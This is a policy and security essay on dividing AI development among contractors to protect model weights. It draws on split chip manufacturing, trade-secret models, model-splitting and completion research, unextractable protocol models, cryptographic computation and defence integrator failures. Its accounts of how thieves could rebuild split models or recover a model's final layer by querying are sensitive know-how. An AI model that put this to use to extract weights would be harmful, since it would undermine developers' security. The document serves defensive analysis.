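Rajendran and colleagues showed that an attacker at the first factory can rule out nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways of joining ten outputs to ten inputs. Design software normally brings a signal into a block only once and divides it inside, so each output has one partner. That leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, possibilities. The attacker can also reject most connections that would form a loop, because designers rarely use loops outside a few easily recognised circuits.

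The attacker's most useful clue is distance, because design software puts connected parts close together to make wires faster and use less power. In C17, the smallest test circuit, the attacker has to find the input port that feeds a particular pin. The right port is 1 unit away and the nearest wrong one is 1.41 units away. Choosing the nearest permitted partner recovered every missing connection in C17.

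Rajendran and colleagues tried this "proximity attack" on nine circuits from ISCAS-85, a standard set of small test designs, with each circuit divided into two blocks. The attack recovered 96 percent of the missing connections on average. For most of the circuits, fewer than 6 percent of the rebuilt design's output bits were wrong.

The division into blocks helped the attacker. Designers also produce "flattened" layouts, in which the software places all the gates together, and many of these clues don't apply there. Wang and colleagues, who published a first version of their work in 2016, used further clues for such layouts:

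- A wire that ends at the top of the lower half usually points towards its destination.
- A gate can drive only a limited electrical load, so it can't feed too many others.
- A connection that would make the signal arrive too late is probably wrong.

The newer "network-flow" attack also matches all the pins at once. The proximity attack takes each pin in turn, so an early mistake can use up a partner that another pin needs. The network-flow attack treats the outputs as suppliers with limited capacity and the inputs as customers, then finds the set of connections with the least total wire. If the answer contains a loop, the software removes the longest guessed connection and tries again. On flattened versions of ISCAS-85 and a second set of test circuits, ITC-99, the network-flow attack did about three times as well as the proximity attack.

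*Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Li, Knechtel and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network that uses measurements and images of the layout. On the ISCAS-85 circuits, it was 1.21 times as accurate as the network-flow attack when the first factory made only one layer of wiring, and 1.12 times as accurate when the factory made three. The neural network took less than 1 percent of the time that the network-flow attack did.

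How much of a split design an attacker can recover varies widely with the circuit and with what the attacker has. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) describes a machine-learning attack that required entire layouts to build its model and recovered only about 2 percent of the missing connections. It also describes an attack that recovered all the connections in seven test circuits by modeling every possible connection as a switch and using a logic-solving program to find the right settings. Attacks of this second type normally require a working chip to check guesses against. An attacker can buy one if the chip is on sale, but probably not if it is used only in secret equipment.

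These attacks work because an efficient layout follows regular patterns, and anyone who knows the patterns can use the visible part to predict the rest. AI training also follows patterns, and developers know roughly how large a model should be and how much data it needs for a given amount of computing. A contractor who knows how many chips a training run will use, and for how many weeks, can therefore estimate the model's size and the amount of data without access to anyone else's compartment.

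### The cost of hiding the pattern

One defence is to make the layout misleading. Rajendran and colleagues did this by swapping pairs of connection points so that the nearest partner was often the wrong one. Most designs needed fewer than 20 swaps. The attacker still got 87 percent of the connections right, but on average 42 percent of the rebuilt circuit's output bits were wrong. The best possible result for the defender is 50 percent, because an attacker who got every bit wrong could reverse them all. In one circuit, half the output bits were wrong even though the attacker got 85 percent of the connections right.

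Layouts designed to mislead an attacker are less efficient. Wang and colleagues put the performance overhead of pin swapping at 25 percent, and the overhead of a different scheme, which moves extra wires into the upper layers, at up to 200 percent. In their own example, swapping two gates lengthened the wiring by 70 percent, while moving the same gates a shorter distance misled the attack and lengthened the wiring by 30 percent.

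Defences can also stop working. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues, 2017) reports that the network-flow attack showed most earlier schemes were highly vulnerable. Later designers tried to make the lower half misleading from the start. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, had the software lay out a deliberately wrong circuit, so that the layout's patterns fit that circuit, and then corrected it in the upper wiring. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* proposes adding a secret key to the lower half and routing it through the upper wiring. It offers a formal definition of security with proofs, and claims an overhead similar to other schemes on large designs.

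The designer also has to choose where to split the chip. If the first factory makes only one layer of wiring, it learns much less, but the trusted factory then needs expensive equipment to make the fine wires of the second and third layers. A split above the fourth layer is cheap but reveals most of the design. In an AI programme, too, the easiest boundaries to set up, such as those around data and computing clusters, don't hide the model.

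### A model of divided trade secrets

Firms also divide secrets among their own employees. Baldwin and Henkel (2014), in *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection*, model an owner whose secret is worth V as long as nobody else uses it. N employees need the secret for their work, and the courts don't protect it. If any of them leaves to start a rival firm, the owner and the rival each earn αV, where α is less than half. Each employee is trustworthy with probability t, and the owner can't tell who is. The owner has three options:

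- Trust everyone, which is worth [tᴺ + α(1 − tᴺ)]V on average.
- License the secret to a competitor in advance, which is worth 2αV.
- Pay everyone enough to stay, which leaves (1 − αN)V.

The third option is expensive because any one employee could earn αV by leaving, so each needs a bonus worth that much.

Now suppose that the owner divides the secret into M equal modules, with a separate team for each. N/M replaces N in the formulas. Here are the results for an invented case in which the secret is worth $100 million, there are eight employees, t is 80 percent and α is 10 percent:

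| Option | One team of eight | Four teams of two |
|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | $25 million | $68 million |
| License the secret | $20 million | $20 million |
| Pay everyone to stay | $20 million | $80 million |

In the undivided firm, the chance that all eight people are trustworthy is 17 percent. After the division, each person can take only a quarter of the secret, so the bonus falls from $10 million to $2.5 million and paying all eight becomes the best option.

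The table assumes that a rival can profit from one module alone. Division is much more effective when the modules are worthless separately, a property Baldwin and Henkel call complementarity, because a rival then needs a defector from every team. With the same figures, each team has a 36 percent chance of including an untrustworthy person, and the chance that all four do is 0.36⁴, or 1.7 percent.

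That calculation also assumes that people decide independently. Baldwin and Henkel use the word "clan" for a group whose members act together, such as a family or close colleagues. If one clan has a member in each of the four teams, the chance of losing everything rises from 1.7 percent to about 20 percent, because a single decision by the clan is enough. Baldwin and Henkel therefore advise keeping a clan within one module. A laboratory that splits a close group of researchers among four compartments could accidentally increase this risk.

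Some firms and rulers have divided secrets successfully. In the eighteenth century, the ruler of Saxony kept the inventor of European porcelain locked in a fortress at Meissen. When the inventor was near death, he had to teach the paste recipe to one successor and the glaze recipe to another. In the 1960s, Michelin made steel belts and finished tyres in separate operations and did not move workers between them, so only a few senior managers knew the whole process.

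IBM had a different experience with its System/360 computers, introduced in the 1960s. Customers could attach disk drives and printers as separate units. Many IBM employees left for new companies that made compatible equipment, because they could sell a single part without building a computer. Baldwin and Henkel conclude that dividing production protects a secret only if outsiders can't use the parts separately.

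The model describes employees who want money, so it is of little use for understanding a spy like Klaus Fuchs, who acted out of political conviction. A bonus would hardly have stopped him. A state can also combine what it gets from one team with something it obtains elsewhere years later.

### Research in countries with weak protection

Multinational companies face the same problem in practice when they do research in countries where imitators can copy freely. For *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, which studied why they went there anyway, Zhao (2006) interviewed researchers and managers at multinational laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2002. Many weren't worried about theft. Some said that imitators lacked the company's internal expertise. Others saw little reason for anyone to steal the work, since software for starting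 up Intel's chips, for example, was useful only with those chips. As projects approached a saleable product, companies watched them more closely or moved them out of China.

Her model has two technologies that are worth more together than apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that they are worth $10 million each alone and $100 million combined, and that the risk of imitation is 5 percent at home and 50 percent abroad. The expected loss is $1.2 million with both projects at home, $7.5 million with one abroad, and $30 million with both abroad. A company might accept the $7.5 million loss in exchange for cheaper researchers. The calculation assumes that imitation of one technology doesn't make imitation of the other more likely.

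To see how common this strategy was, Zhao examined the patents of 1,567 American firms, 227 of which used inventors in countries with weak intellectual property protection. She estimated how much a firm used a technology internally by measuring how often its later patents cited its own earlier ones. Inventions from those countries had more of these internal citations, and firms with research there had stronger internal links overall.

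This fits her explanation but isn't direct evidence that dividing research prevented theft. The study counted citations, not losses from theft, and patents are public documents. Firms that already work in a closely connected way may also find it easier to open laboratories abroad.

### Applying the comparison to AI

Two factories can split the work of making a chip because the fifth layer of wiring joins the fourth at points fixed in advance. The first factory can finish the lower layers without knowing what the second will add above them. Model weights have no comparable boundary during training, because the software adjusts all of them together. Engineers can split a finished network between two layers, but someone who holds one part may be able to train a replacement for the other.

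Mistakes also matter less when rebuilding a model than when rebuilding a chip. A few wrong wires can ruin a chip's output, so pin swapping works even though the attacker gets most connections right. A model can still be useful when its weights are slightly wrong. For example, developers often compress a model by storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen, and it still works. A defence that leaves a thief with an imperfect copy may therefore do little good.

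Most people who stole a complete chip design would still need a factory to make the chip. An untrusted factory could already make it, which is why chip designers hide part of the design from the factory. In an AI programme, the performer with the largest computing cluster is in a similar position because it could most easily repeat a training run. It should therefore learn as little as possible about the methods and data, although this protection ends once it has the weights.

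Complementarity is probably the most useful idea for choosing what to give to outside contractors. Contractors can write code that works only with a laboratory's private hardware, or tests for its internal tools, because these would be worth little to a thief. The laboratory should keep work on better training methods inside, because any rival with its own data and chips can use them. Common file formats and public software for running models make the programme's work easier, but the IBM case suggests that they also help a thief, who can run stolen weights without rebuilding the rest of the system.

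Chip researchers tested their split designs by trying to defeat them, and an AI programme could do the same before it signs contracts. It could give a few of its engineers the published research and everything one performer would hold, then give them a month to rebuild as much of the rest as they can. It should repeat the test with the combined files of any two performers that share staff or a parent company.

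## Dividing the weights so that no holder has a working model

Model splitting divides a model's weights among parties so that each holds a different part and all must cooperate to run it. How well this protects the model depends largely on how much it would cost one party to train a replacement for the part it lacks.

### How two parties train one model

A neural network is a series of layers. Each takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them with its own weights and passes on the results, called activations. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, a DeepMind study, describe a simple division in which Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. One training step goes as follows:

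1. Alice runs a batch of data through her layer.
2. She sends the activations to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the result with the correct answers and works out how to adjust his weights.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, numbers that show how changes in her activations would affect the error.
5. Alice uses the gradients to adjust her layer.

Neither Alice nor Bob can train or run the model alone, so each has a veto. Alice sees the question and Bob sees the answer, but in a longer chain the holders in the middle see only activations. Their veto is of little use because they can't tell what a request is for. To make it meaningful, the programme would have to show them the requests, and more people would then know what the model is used for.

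Splitting also slows the model down. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token must pass through every part before the next can start. If two holders are 1,000 kilometres apart, a signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to go there and back, which adds about 10 seconds to an answer of 1,000 tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of delay as a fundamental disadvantage of split models. The holders can work on other users' requests while they wait, so splitting reduces the system's total output less than it slows each user's answer.

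### The cost of completing a split model

Model completion means retraining the missing part of a split model from the part one holds. Martic and colleagues assume a strong attacker, such as a Bob who has all the training data and lacks only Alice's layer. They measure how hard his task is with a ratio:

hardness = expected cost of retraining to a given level ÷ cost of the original training to the same level

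Retraining is measured in training steps, and the ratio uses the fastest retraining method available. The ratio can't exceed 1, because Bob could always train from scratch. It is a version of the completion cost for someone who already has the data and methods.

The level can be the model's best performance or one that recovers some fraction of the improvement from training. For example, if training reduced a network's error rate from 100 percent to 20 percent, 80 percent recovery means an error rate of 36 percent.

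For each experiment, the researchers trained a network, reset one part of it to random numbers and retrained it. They used two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and three game-playing systems, A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA. Retraining all the weights usually worked better than retraining only the reset part and freezing the rest. The ranges below show how the typical amount of retraining varied with the part they reset, using the better method in each case.

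| Network | Cost of full recovery | Cost of 80 percent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet-50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, with its saved experience | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| Rainbow, without it | 70–71% | 59–66% |

Fully recovering IMPALA took 39 to 51 percent as much training as the original run, so the usual summary of the study is that completing a model takes about 40 percent as much training as starting from scratch. But a thief may be satisfied with partial recovery, which took very little training for the image networks. The last column gives shares of the training originally needed to reach the 80 percent level, so the figures would be even smaller as shares of the whole run.

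The number of missing weights made little difference. A3C's first layer has less than 1 percent of the weights but took 66 percent of the original training to recover, while its largest layer has 93 percent of the weights and took 33 percent. A version of AlexNet with 55 million weights was no harder to complete than one with 7 million. Counting weights is therefore no better than counting parts for estimating how much training a performer needs to complete the model.

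Rainbow learns from a store of its own past play, and Martic and colleagues found that completing a partial copy of it took much less training when the attacker had the store from the fully trained system. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, so logs of a model's successful attempts at tasks could help a thief in the same way. These logs probably need protection similar to that given to the weights.

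All these figures are upper limits on how much retraining an attacker would need. The researchers tried only a few methods and thought that much faster ones probably existed. The ResNet-50 results also look suspiciously uniform. Training usually starts with large adjustments to the weights and ends with small ones, and the researchers switched to smaller adjustments a third of the way through retraining. The model fully recovered soon after that switch, whichever part they had reset, so an attacker who switched earlier might have needed less retraining.

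Martic and colleagues always removed whole layers or blocks. They expected that a model would be easier to complete if each party instead held some of the connections in every layer, because dropout, a common technique, already trains networks to work with some connections missing.

### What has changed with language models

AlexNet and ResNet-50 have roughly 25 million weights each, so a trillion-parameter model is about 40,000 times larger. Researchers have studied completion much less at that size. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted little earlier work on splitting models for shared control and called for more tests. Two years later, Casper and colleagues wrote that the effects of model size and of the share kept hidden were still poorly understood, but that attackers have the advantage when both the model and its hidden part are small.

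Language models with missing weights may be fairly easy to restore, at least partly, because nearly all of them have skip connections. These add a layer's input to its output, so later layers still receive something useful if one layer fails. ResNet-50 has skip connections and AlexNet does not, which may be why partial recovery of ResNet-50 was so easy.

Engineers have also tried deleting layers from trained language models to make them cheaper. Some models can lose a large share of their later layers and, after a little retraining, still do nearly as well on multiple-choice tests, although they tend to get worse at mathematics and other long reasoning. A holder who lacks only those layers may therefore already have a model good enough for some purposes.

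The final layer is a particularly poor choice for the secret part, because *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that outsiders could recover it from some commercial models just by querying them.

### Making stolen pieces incompatible

When many strangers run a split model together, an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until they have collected every piece. Pluralis, the company behind the Agora run, wants to build networks that run models this way. Its founder, Long, argued in 2024 that people would contribute computing power only if they could earn money from the finished model, and that nobody would pay them if a participant could extract the weights and run the model more cheaply elsewhere.

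*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes constantly changing the pieces of a model without changing what the whole model computes. Suppose one holder multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. They choose a random number, say 2. The first holder multiplies her weight by 2 and the second divides his by 2, which gives 12 and 2.5, and the product is still 30. Next time the random number is 4, and the weights become 48 and 0.625. A thief who combined the 12 from the first version with the 0.625 from the second would have a model that multiplies by 7.5 instead of 30.

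The real scheme uses matrices, which are grids of numbers. Call the last matrix in one holder's part V and the first matrix in the next holder's part U. The two holders share a random matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, which undoes it, and update their weights:

V becomes VT

U becomes T⁻¹U

(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

They then delete T and repeat the procedure later with a new one. Someone who has V from step 3 and U from step 7 would need the product T₄T₅T₆T₇ to fit them together. Taking part at step 7 would reveal T₇ but not the other three. In the larger of the two language models the researchers used, each of these matrices has about 4 million entries, so guessing them is not feasible. Pieces taken one step apart can be fitted together, so newcomers must wait two steps before joining.

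Skip connections strengthen this protection. They carry a signal past the layer's own weights, so the scheme inserts another matrix, Q, into that route and updates it from both sides:

Q becomes T₁⁻¹QT₂

T₁ is the random matrix shared with the previous holder, and T₂ is the one shared with the next holder. A piece therefore fits only if both its neighbours come from about the same time, and the attacker needs the entire model from within three consecutive steps. Without Q, the attacker could collect matching pairs of neighbours one at a time, over a much longer period.

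### Overheads and recovery costs

The researchers tested the scheme's effect on two finished models, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). With the weights stored at 32 bits each, the models' predictions were practically the same after 10,000 changes. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were useless, unless each holder kept a more precise copy of their part on disk and made the changes to that copy.

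With one change every 30 seconds, Llama took about 3 percent longer to answer, sent 0.1 percent more data between holders and needed 10 percent more memory. Long and colleagues report that one change takes 0.05 seconds, which is less than 0.2 percent of 30 seconds, so the 3 percent presumably covers all of the model's layers.

The scheme added 1.6 percent to training time and less than 1 percent to memory use. Three sizes of the older GPT-2 design learned as well with the scheme as without it. The scheme doesn't work with Adam, a very common procedure for updating weights, because Adam keeps a record of squared gradients that the holders can't convert when they change the matrices, so the researchers used a newer procedure, Muon.

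Researchers tested what a thief could do with mismatched pieces by joining layers of the Llama model, each taken from a different step. The combined model performed about as badly as an untrained one. They then retrained it and measured its perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train from scratch. Reaching 17 took at least 80 percent of a full training run of 20 billion tokens.

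Long's 2024 paper set a higher standard, under which no group could extract a usable model with less computing than training it from scratch would take. The 2026 paper argues that most attackers could not obtain even 10 percent of that computing. That is reasonable for a network of volunteers, but a state with its own data centres could supply that much.

In the earlier example of a $1,000 million programme, 60 percent of pretraining would be $360 million. A thief with the data, the methods and a full set of mismatched base weights would then have a completion cost of 46 percent, compared with 70 percent without any weights and 10 percent with an intact copy. Nobody knows whether the 60 percent figure would hold for a frontier model, which might have a thousand times as many parameters.

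The tests of attacks were also limited. The retraining used standard methods, and a determined attacker would look for better ones. The paper discusses another attack, which uses the activations that pass between holders and would reduce the compute needed for recovery almost to zero. The researchers argue that its requirements are impractical and that routine checks on the activations would expose it, but they report no experiment on this. They ran all experiments on single machines and did not study leaks through timing or shared hardware. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports a successful attack on earlier lightweight schemes that scramble the weights of models stored on users' devices. In tests on a small language model, the attack recovered almost everything.

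### The chance of collecting every piece

Long and colleagues give an approximate formula for the chance that an attacker collects a complete, compatible set of pieces by joining the network repeatedly:

chance ≈ (T − 2)(3pR)ˢ

In this formula, T is the number of times the holders have changed their matrices, p is the attacker's share of all the computers, R is the number of copies of each piece, and S is the number of pieces. The 3 comes from the three consecutive steps.

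In an invented example, a network has 32 pieces, with ten copies of each spread over 320 computers, and makes a million changes, one every 30 seconds for nearly a year. An attacker with four computers has 1.25 percent of the total, so 3pR is 0.375 and the chance of success is about 2 in 100 million. Without the changing matrices, the same attacker would have an even chance of collecting all 32 pieces after about 31 random reassignments.

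With eight computers, 3pR is 0.75 and the formula gives 100. A probability can't be more than 1, so the formula no longer puts a useful limit on the risk. The longer expression it simplifies gives about 0.2 percent, and even that is too high, since eight computers can occupy at most 24 of the 32 pieces in three steps. Both versions also assume far more computers than places to fill, whereas in this example the numbers are equal.

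Still, the calculation shows that the guarantee weakens quickly as one participant controls more computers. The paper suggests keeping 3pR below about 0.2, which would limit an attacker in this network to two computers. Extra copies of each piece raise the risk in the same way, but the network needs some in case a computer fails.

### Computing on weights that nobody can read

In all these schemes, each holder has real layers that they can read and build on. Cryptography can take away that head start.

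Secure multiparty computation (MPC) divides every number into random-looking shares. For example, two people can share the number 7 if one holds 63, the other holds 44, and only the last two digits of the sum, 107, count. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. The holders can add two secret numbers by adding their own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a neural network needs billions of multiplications for every token.

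Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result without decrypting them. Several parties can divide the decryption key among themselves and so share control of the model.

MPC can keep data secret from someone who has too few shares, even if they have unlimited computing power, but it fails if enough holders collude. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pencil* that two colluding servers are enough to break most MPC systems for training. Some systems stay secure unless everyone colludes, but they are much slower. HE's security depends on keeping the key safe and on mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard to solve.

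| Method | What one holder has | What defeats it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain splitting | Readable layers | Pooling all the parts, or retraining | Network delay |
| Splitting with changing matrices | Readable layers that fit only others from about the same time | Pooling parts from the same time, or more expensive retraining | Network delay and about 3% more time per answer |
| MPC | Random-looking numbers | Collusion, often by only two holders | More than 24 times the computing, in 2018, and heavy network traffic |
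| HE | Encrypted numbers | Obtaining the key or breaking the encryption | More than 1,000 times the computing, in 2018 |

The 2018 figures come from Martic and colleagues, who concluded that neither technique was practical for training large networks. Even the 24-fold increase would raise the cost of a $600 million pretraining run to more than $14 billion. Martic and colleagues also estimated that MPC sends at least 16 bytes over the network for each multiplication. At that rate, a model like Mistral Large 4, which uses about 52 billion parameters per token, would require roughly 830 gigabytes of traffic per token. Newer methods process whole matrices at once and send far less.

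These techniques have improved but are still far from practical for frontier models. In 2023, an MPC system called PUMA ran a language model with 7 billion parameters and took about five minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would have taken nearly two days. Later systems are faster. Liu and colleagues combined MPC and HE to adapt an existing image network with 23 million parameters to a new task in less than eight hours. Their system hides the model from the companies that supply data but gives the model's owner all the weights, so it wouldn't serve the purpose here. Casper and colleagues say that existing HE systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters in practice.

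A programme could use MPC or HE now for something small and sensitive, such as a classifier that screens requests.

### A programme with a few known performers

A national programme would have perhaps three or four large contractors with known identities. It could fix by contract which layers each one holds, so nobody could collect the pieces by rejoining under false names. The danger would be collusion between contractors, or one spy service with agents in every company. The formula does not apply here, because it holds only if any attacker controls a tiny share of the computers. Long and colleagues also assume that most participants are honest, but two dishonest contractors out of three would be a majority.

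Changing the matrices would still help against outsiders. A hacker who broke into one performer in March and another in June would have pieces that don't fit together. This works only if the performers delete each random matrix after using it, and a company that holds the same layers for months could secretly keep a record of them. The programme should therefore generate and erase the matrices in secure hardware that the performers don't control.

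A programme that backs up all the parts on the same date, so that it can restart after a failure, creates a complete, working copy of the model. If one office stores that copy, it has the complete capability that the split was meant to deny everyone. Each performer could instead back up its own part, but the programme could then lose months of training if a performer failed or quit.

The split also has to begin before training, because a laboratory that divides a model it has already trained must find and destroy every earlier full copy, including those held by its post-training teams. It may be easier to split only the next model.

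Unextractable models are also harder to supervise. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the weights for safety problems or switch the model off, which is partly intended in an open network. A few contractors could agree to run inspections together and to stop when the government tells them to, but the programme would have to write this into their contracts before training starts.

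The trial rebuild that a programme runs before it signs contracts should also cover the weights, because the difficulty of completing a model depends heavily on which part is missing. Engineers can take a smaller model of the same design, remove each performer's proposed share in turn, and try to rebuild it. Martic and colleagues also suggest designing networks to be hard to complete. If every division lets one performer easily rebuild the rest, the programme should give that performer's share to whichever performer it trusts most, or keep it in government hands.

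## Who puts the parts together

However a programme divides its data, methods and weights, an integrator has to join the results into a working model. The first joined version usually performs worse than expected, and the integrator needs more than a list of file formats to find out why and decide which performer should change what.

Suppose a new model is poor at arithmetic. The data may contain wrong solutions, the software may cut numbers into awkward tokens, the updates to the weights may be too large, or some chips may be faulty. Each performer can show that its part passed its tests. To find the cause, the integrator has to run experiments that vary one part at a time, and she can't design them without understanding the parts. After a year or two of this work, she knows nearly everything of value in the programme, including what failed. Los Alamos had the same role in the Manhattan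 Project, and the most damaging spies worked there.

### Parnas on hiding design decisions

Software engineers have studied how to divide a system so that people can work on one part without knowing the others. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and produces every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the end. It then sorts the versions alphabetically, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

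The first division follows the order of processing. One programmer writes the part that reads the lines, the next writes the part that shifts the words, and others write the parts that sort and print. Each part works directly on tables that earlier parts leave in memory, so all the programmers must know how those tables store the text. If they stop packing four characters into each memory word, every part has to change.

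In the second division, one part stores the lines, and no other part relies on how it does so. The others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line ten, so a change in packing affects only the storage part. Parnas calls this information hiding, because each part hides one design decision from the rest. He thought people could understand the first version only as a whole but could study the second version one part at a time.

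A programme that gives data to one performer, pretraining to another and post-training to a third uses the first kind of division. Each performer needs to know a lot about what the previous one did. Parnas's approach would instead give each performer a decision that the others don't need to know. For example, the algorithm performer might supply the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) as sealed software that other performers can run but not read.

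Parnas wanted to limit what programmers know mainly to make programs better. The blog post *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016) quotes an earlier paper in which he argues that programmers will use whatever they know, so they should not have information they should not use. He considered such limits inside a development group far more important than keeping the same information from competitors. Need-to-know can therefore be good engineering, as General Groves claimed, if the boundaries are in the right places.

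Compartmentalizing development does less to limit what the integrator has. Parnas points out that two programs divided in different ways could be identical once assembled. Whoever holds the assembled program has the result of every hidden decision, and the same is true of a file of model weights.

### Firms that know more than they make

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether an organisation's structure matches that of the system it builds. In its simplest example, Bob's task depends on Alice's and Carol's task depends on neither. The hypothesis predicts that Alice and Bob will have some tie, such as regular conversation or a shared employer, and that Carol won't need one. A compartment can therefore separate Alice from Carol with little disruption, but putting one between Alice and Bob cuts a tie that the work requires.

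Of 50 studies that looked for this pattern in firms and industries, 35 found it clearly, 11 found it in part and four did not find it. The studies of performance are more useful for designing a programme. In ten of them, organisations did badly because they had divided the work before they knew how the parts affected one another, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Ford moved quickly to hand the design and testing of large sections of its cars to suppliers, and failed. Hyundai took longer to identify and resolve the connections between sections, and seemed to be succeeding.

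In another 20 studies, firms' knowledge extended beyond the tasks they performed themselves. All 20 reported good performance. Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers like to study successful firms, so some failures may have gone unreported. They think the strategy works because complex systems with changing technology contain connections that even their designers have not noticed, and broader knowledge helps a firm find them.

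*Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, by Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, used a study of aircraft engine control systems to explain why such firms "know more than they make". Engine makers bought much of this equipment from suppliers but kept engineers who understood it, because a change in the controls could affect the whole engine. A companion paper by Brusoni and Prencipe, *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001), criticises the assumption that a firm no longer needs to understand something once it stops making it.

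An AI integrator would be in the engine maker's position. If it knew only the formats performers use to deliver their parts, it could assemble a model but would have trouble repairing one. A programme can limit how many people do this job and what they can take with them, but they will probably still need broad knowledge of the parts.

In ten of 18 studies of open collaborative projects, Colfer and Baldwin found no match between the structure of the work and the ties among the people doing it. Open-source volunteers could work on closely connected code with few formal links to each other, largely because they could all read the code and see each other's changes. A compartmentalized programme would have to forbid that access, so it could not rely on the same way of coordinating.

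How a programme divides its people can also change what they build. *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2008) compared similar software products from tightly knit companies and from loose groups of contributors. The loose groups wrote more modular software, and the potential for one design change to spread to other components differed by a factor of up to eight. Separated AI teams might likewise come to build models from separable parts, even if a single model would work better.

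### Future Combat Systems

In 2003 the US Army hired Boeing as "lead systems integrator" for Future Combat Systems, a family of manned and unmanned vehicles and other equipment connected by a new information network. The Army wanted 14 major systems, with 63 million lines of software, developed at the same time in about five and a half years, which was less time than it normally took to develop one weapon.

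The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Defense Acquisitions* (June 2007) examines the arrangement and gives three reasons why the Army didn't do the job itself. Army officials found it hard to work across the Army's traditional branches, they lacked skills in areas such as large networks, and there were too few of them. GAO calls this workforce "compartmentalized". The Army hadn't divided its staff for secrecy, but the division left nobody in the Army who could manage the whole system, so it hired a company to do that.

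Boeing was then both a contractor with a product to deliver and the Army's partner in deciding what that product should be. The firms that built the vehicles had contracts with Boeing and none with the Army. GAO saw some benefit in the partnership, since Boeing and the Army could change priorities quickly, but warned that the Army might find it hard to oversee a company it worked with so closely. The office of the secretary of defense could have provided an independent check, but it had let the Army base budget requests on the Army's own cost estimates, although the office's were much higher.

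The payment terms also did little to make Boeing accountable for results. The development contract was worth $17.5 billion, including up to about $2.3 billion in fees, and required Boeing to make its best efforts. By the critical design review, planned for 2011, the Army would have paid more than 80 percent of the costs and Boeing could have earned more than 80 percent of its fee. In earlier weapon programmes, most cost growth had come after their critical design reviews.

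In 2007, estimates of the total cost of the Army's Future Combat Systems programme started at $163 billion. Earlier that year, GAO's testimony *Defense Acquisitions* had reported an estimate of $203 billion to $234 billion, far above the Army's figure. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, after spending roughly $18 billion. According to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*, it was the largest acquisition the Army had ever planned, and some of the work continued in later programmes.

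Boeing's role was only one of the causes. Most of the technologies the Army needed were immature when development began, and a government integrator would have faced the same schedule. But the case is fairly good evidence that a customer that hires an integrator because it can't see the whole system will also have trouble judging the integrator's work.

### Deepwater and the limits Congress set

The Coast Guard had a similar experience with Deepwater, a plan to replace or modernise its ships, aircraft and communications. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as integrator. The two companies also built much of the equipment, so the integrator often chose its own owners as suppliers.

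One of the first projects lengthened old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The hulls of the converted boats buckled, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard took all eight out of service, at a loss of nearly $100 million. The estimated cost of the whole programme rose from about $17 billion to $24 billion, partly because the Coast Guard gained new duties after the attacks of September 2001. GAO had warned in 2004 that the Coast Guard had too few trained staff to supervise the contractor and no good way to measure its performance or make sure suppliers competed. In 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over as integrator.

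Congress responded to both programmes. A law for the 2007 fiscal year barred a lead systems integrator on a major defence system from having a direct financial interest in building the system's components, with some exceptions. In January 2008, Congress also barred the Defense Department from awarding new contracts for this role on a major system, starting in October 2010, to any company that was not already performing it on that system. A 2010 law placed similar limits on the Coast Guard.

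These limits might not apply to an AI programme. The defence rules would not cover a Department of Energy programme, and lawyers could argue about whether a trained model is a "major system". Whether or not the limits applied, an AI company that acted as integrator would have a conflict of interest, because it would examine its rivals' methods and decide which of them to use while selling its own models.

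### Why a training run is hard to divide

An aircraft engine and its controls are at least separate objects, and a specification defines how they fit together. In a training run, the data, the network design and the optimiser all affect the same weights, and a good choice for one depends on the others.

One example is the training of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google researchers described in 2022. At about 20 points during training, the model's error rate jumped suddenly, which hadn't happened with the smaller versions. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the jump didn't recur. When the researchers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the error rate didn't jump. They concluded that bad data alone wasn't the cause, and that a jump happened only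 when the model trained on particular data while its weights were in a particular state.

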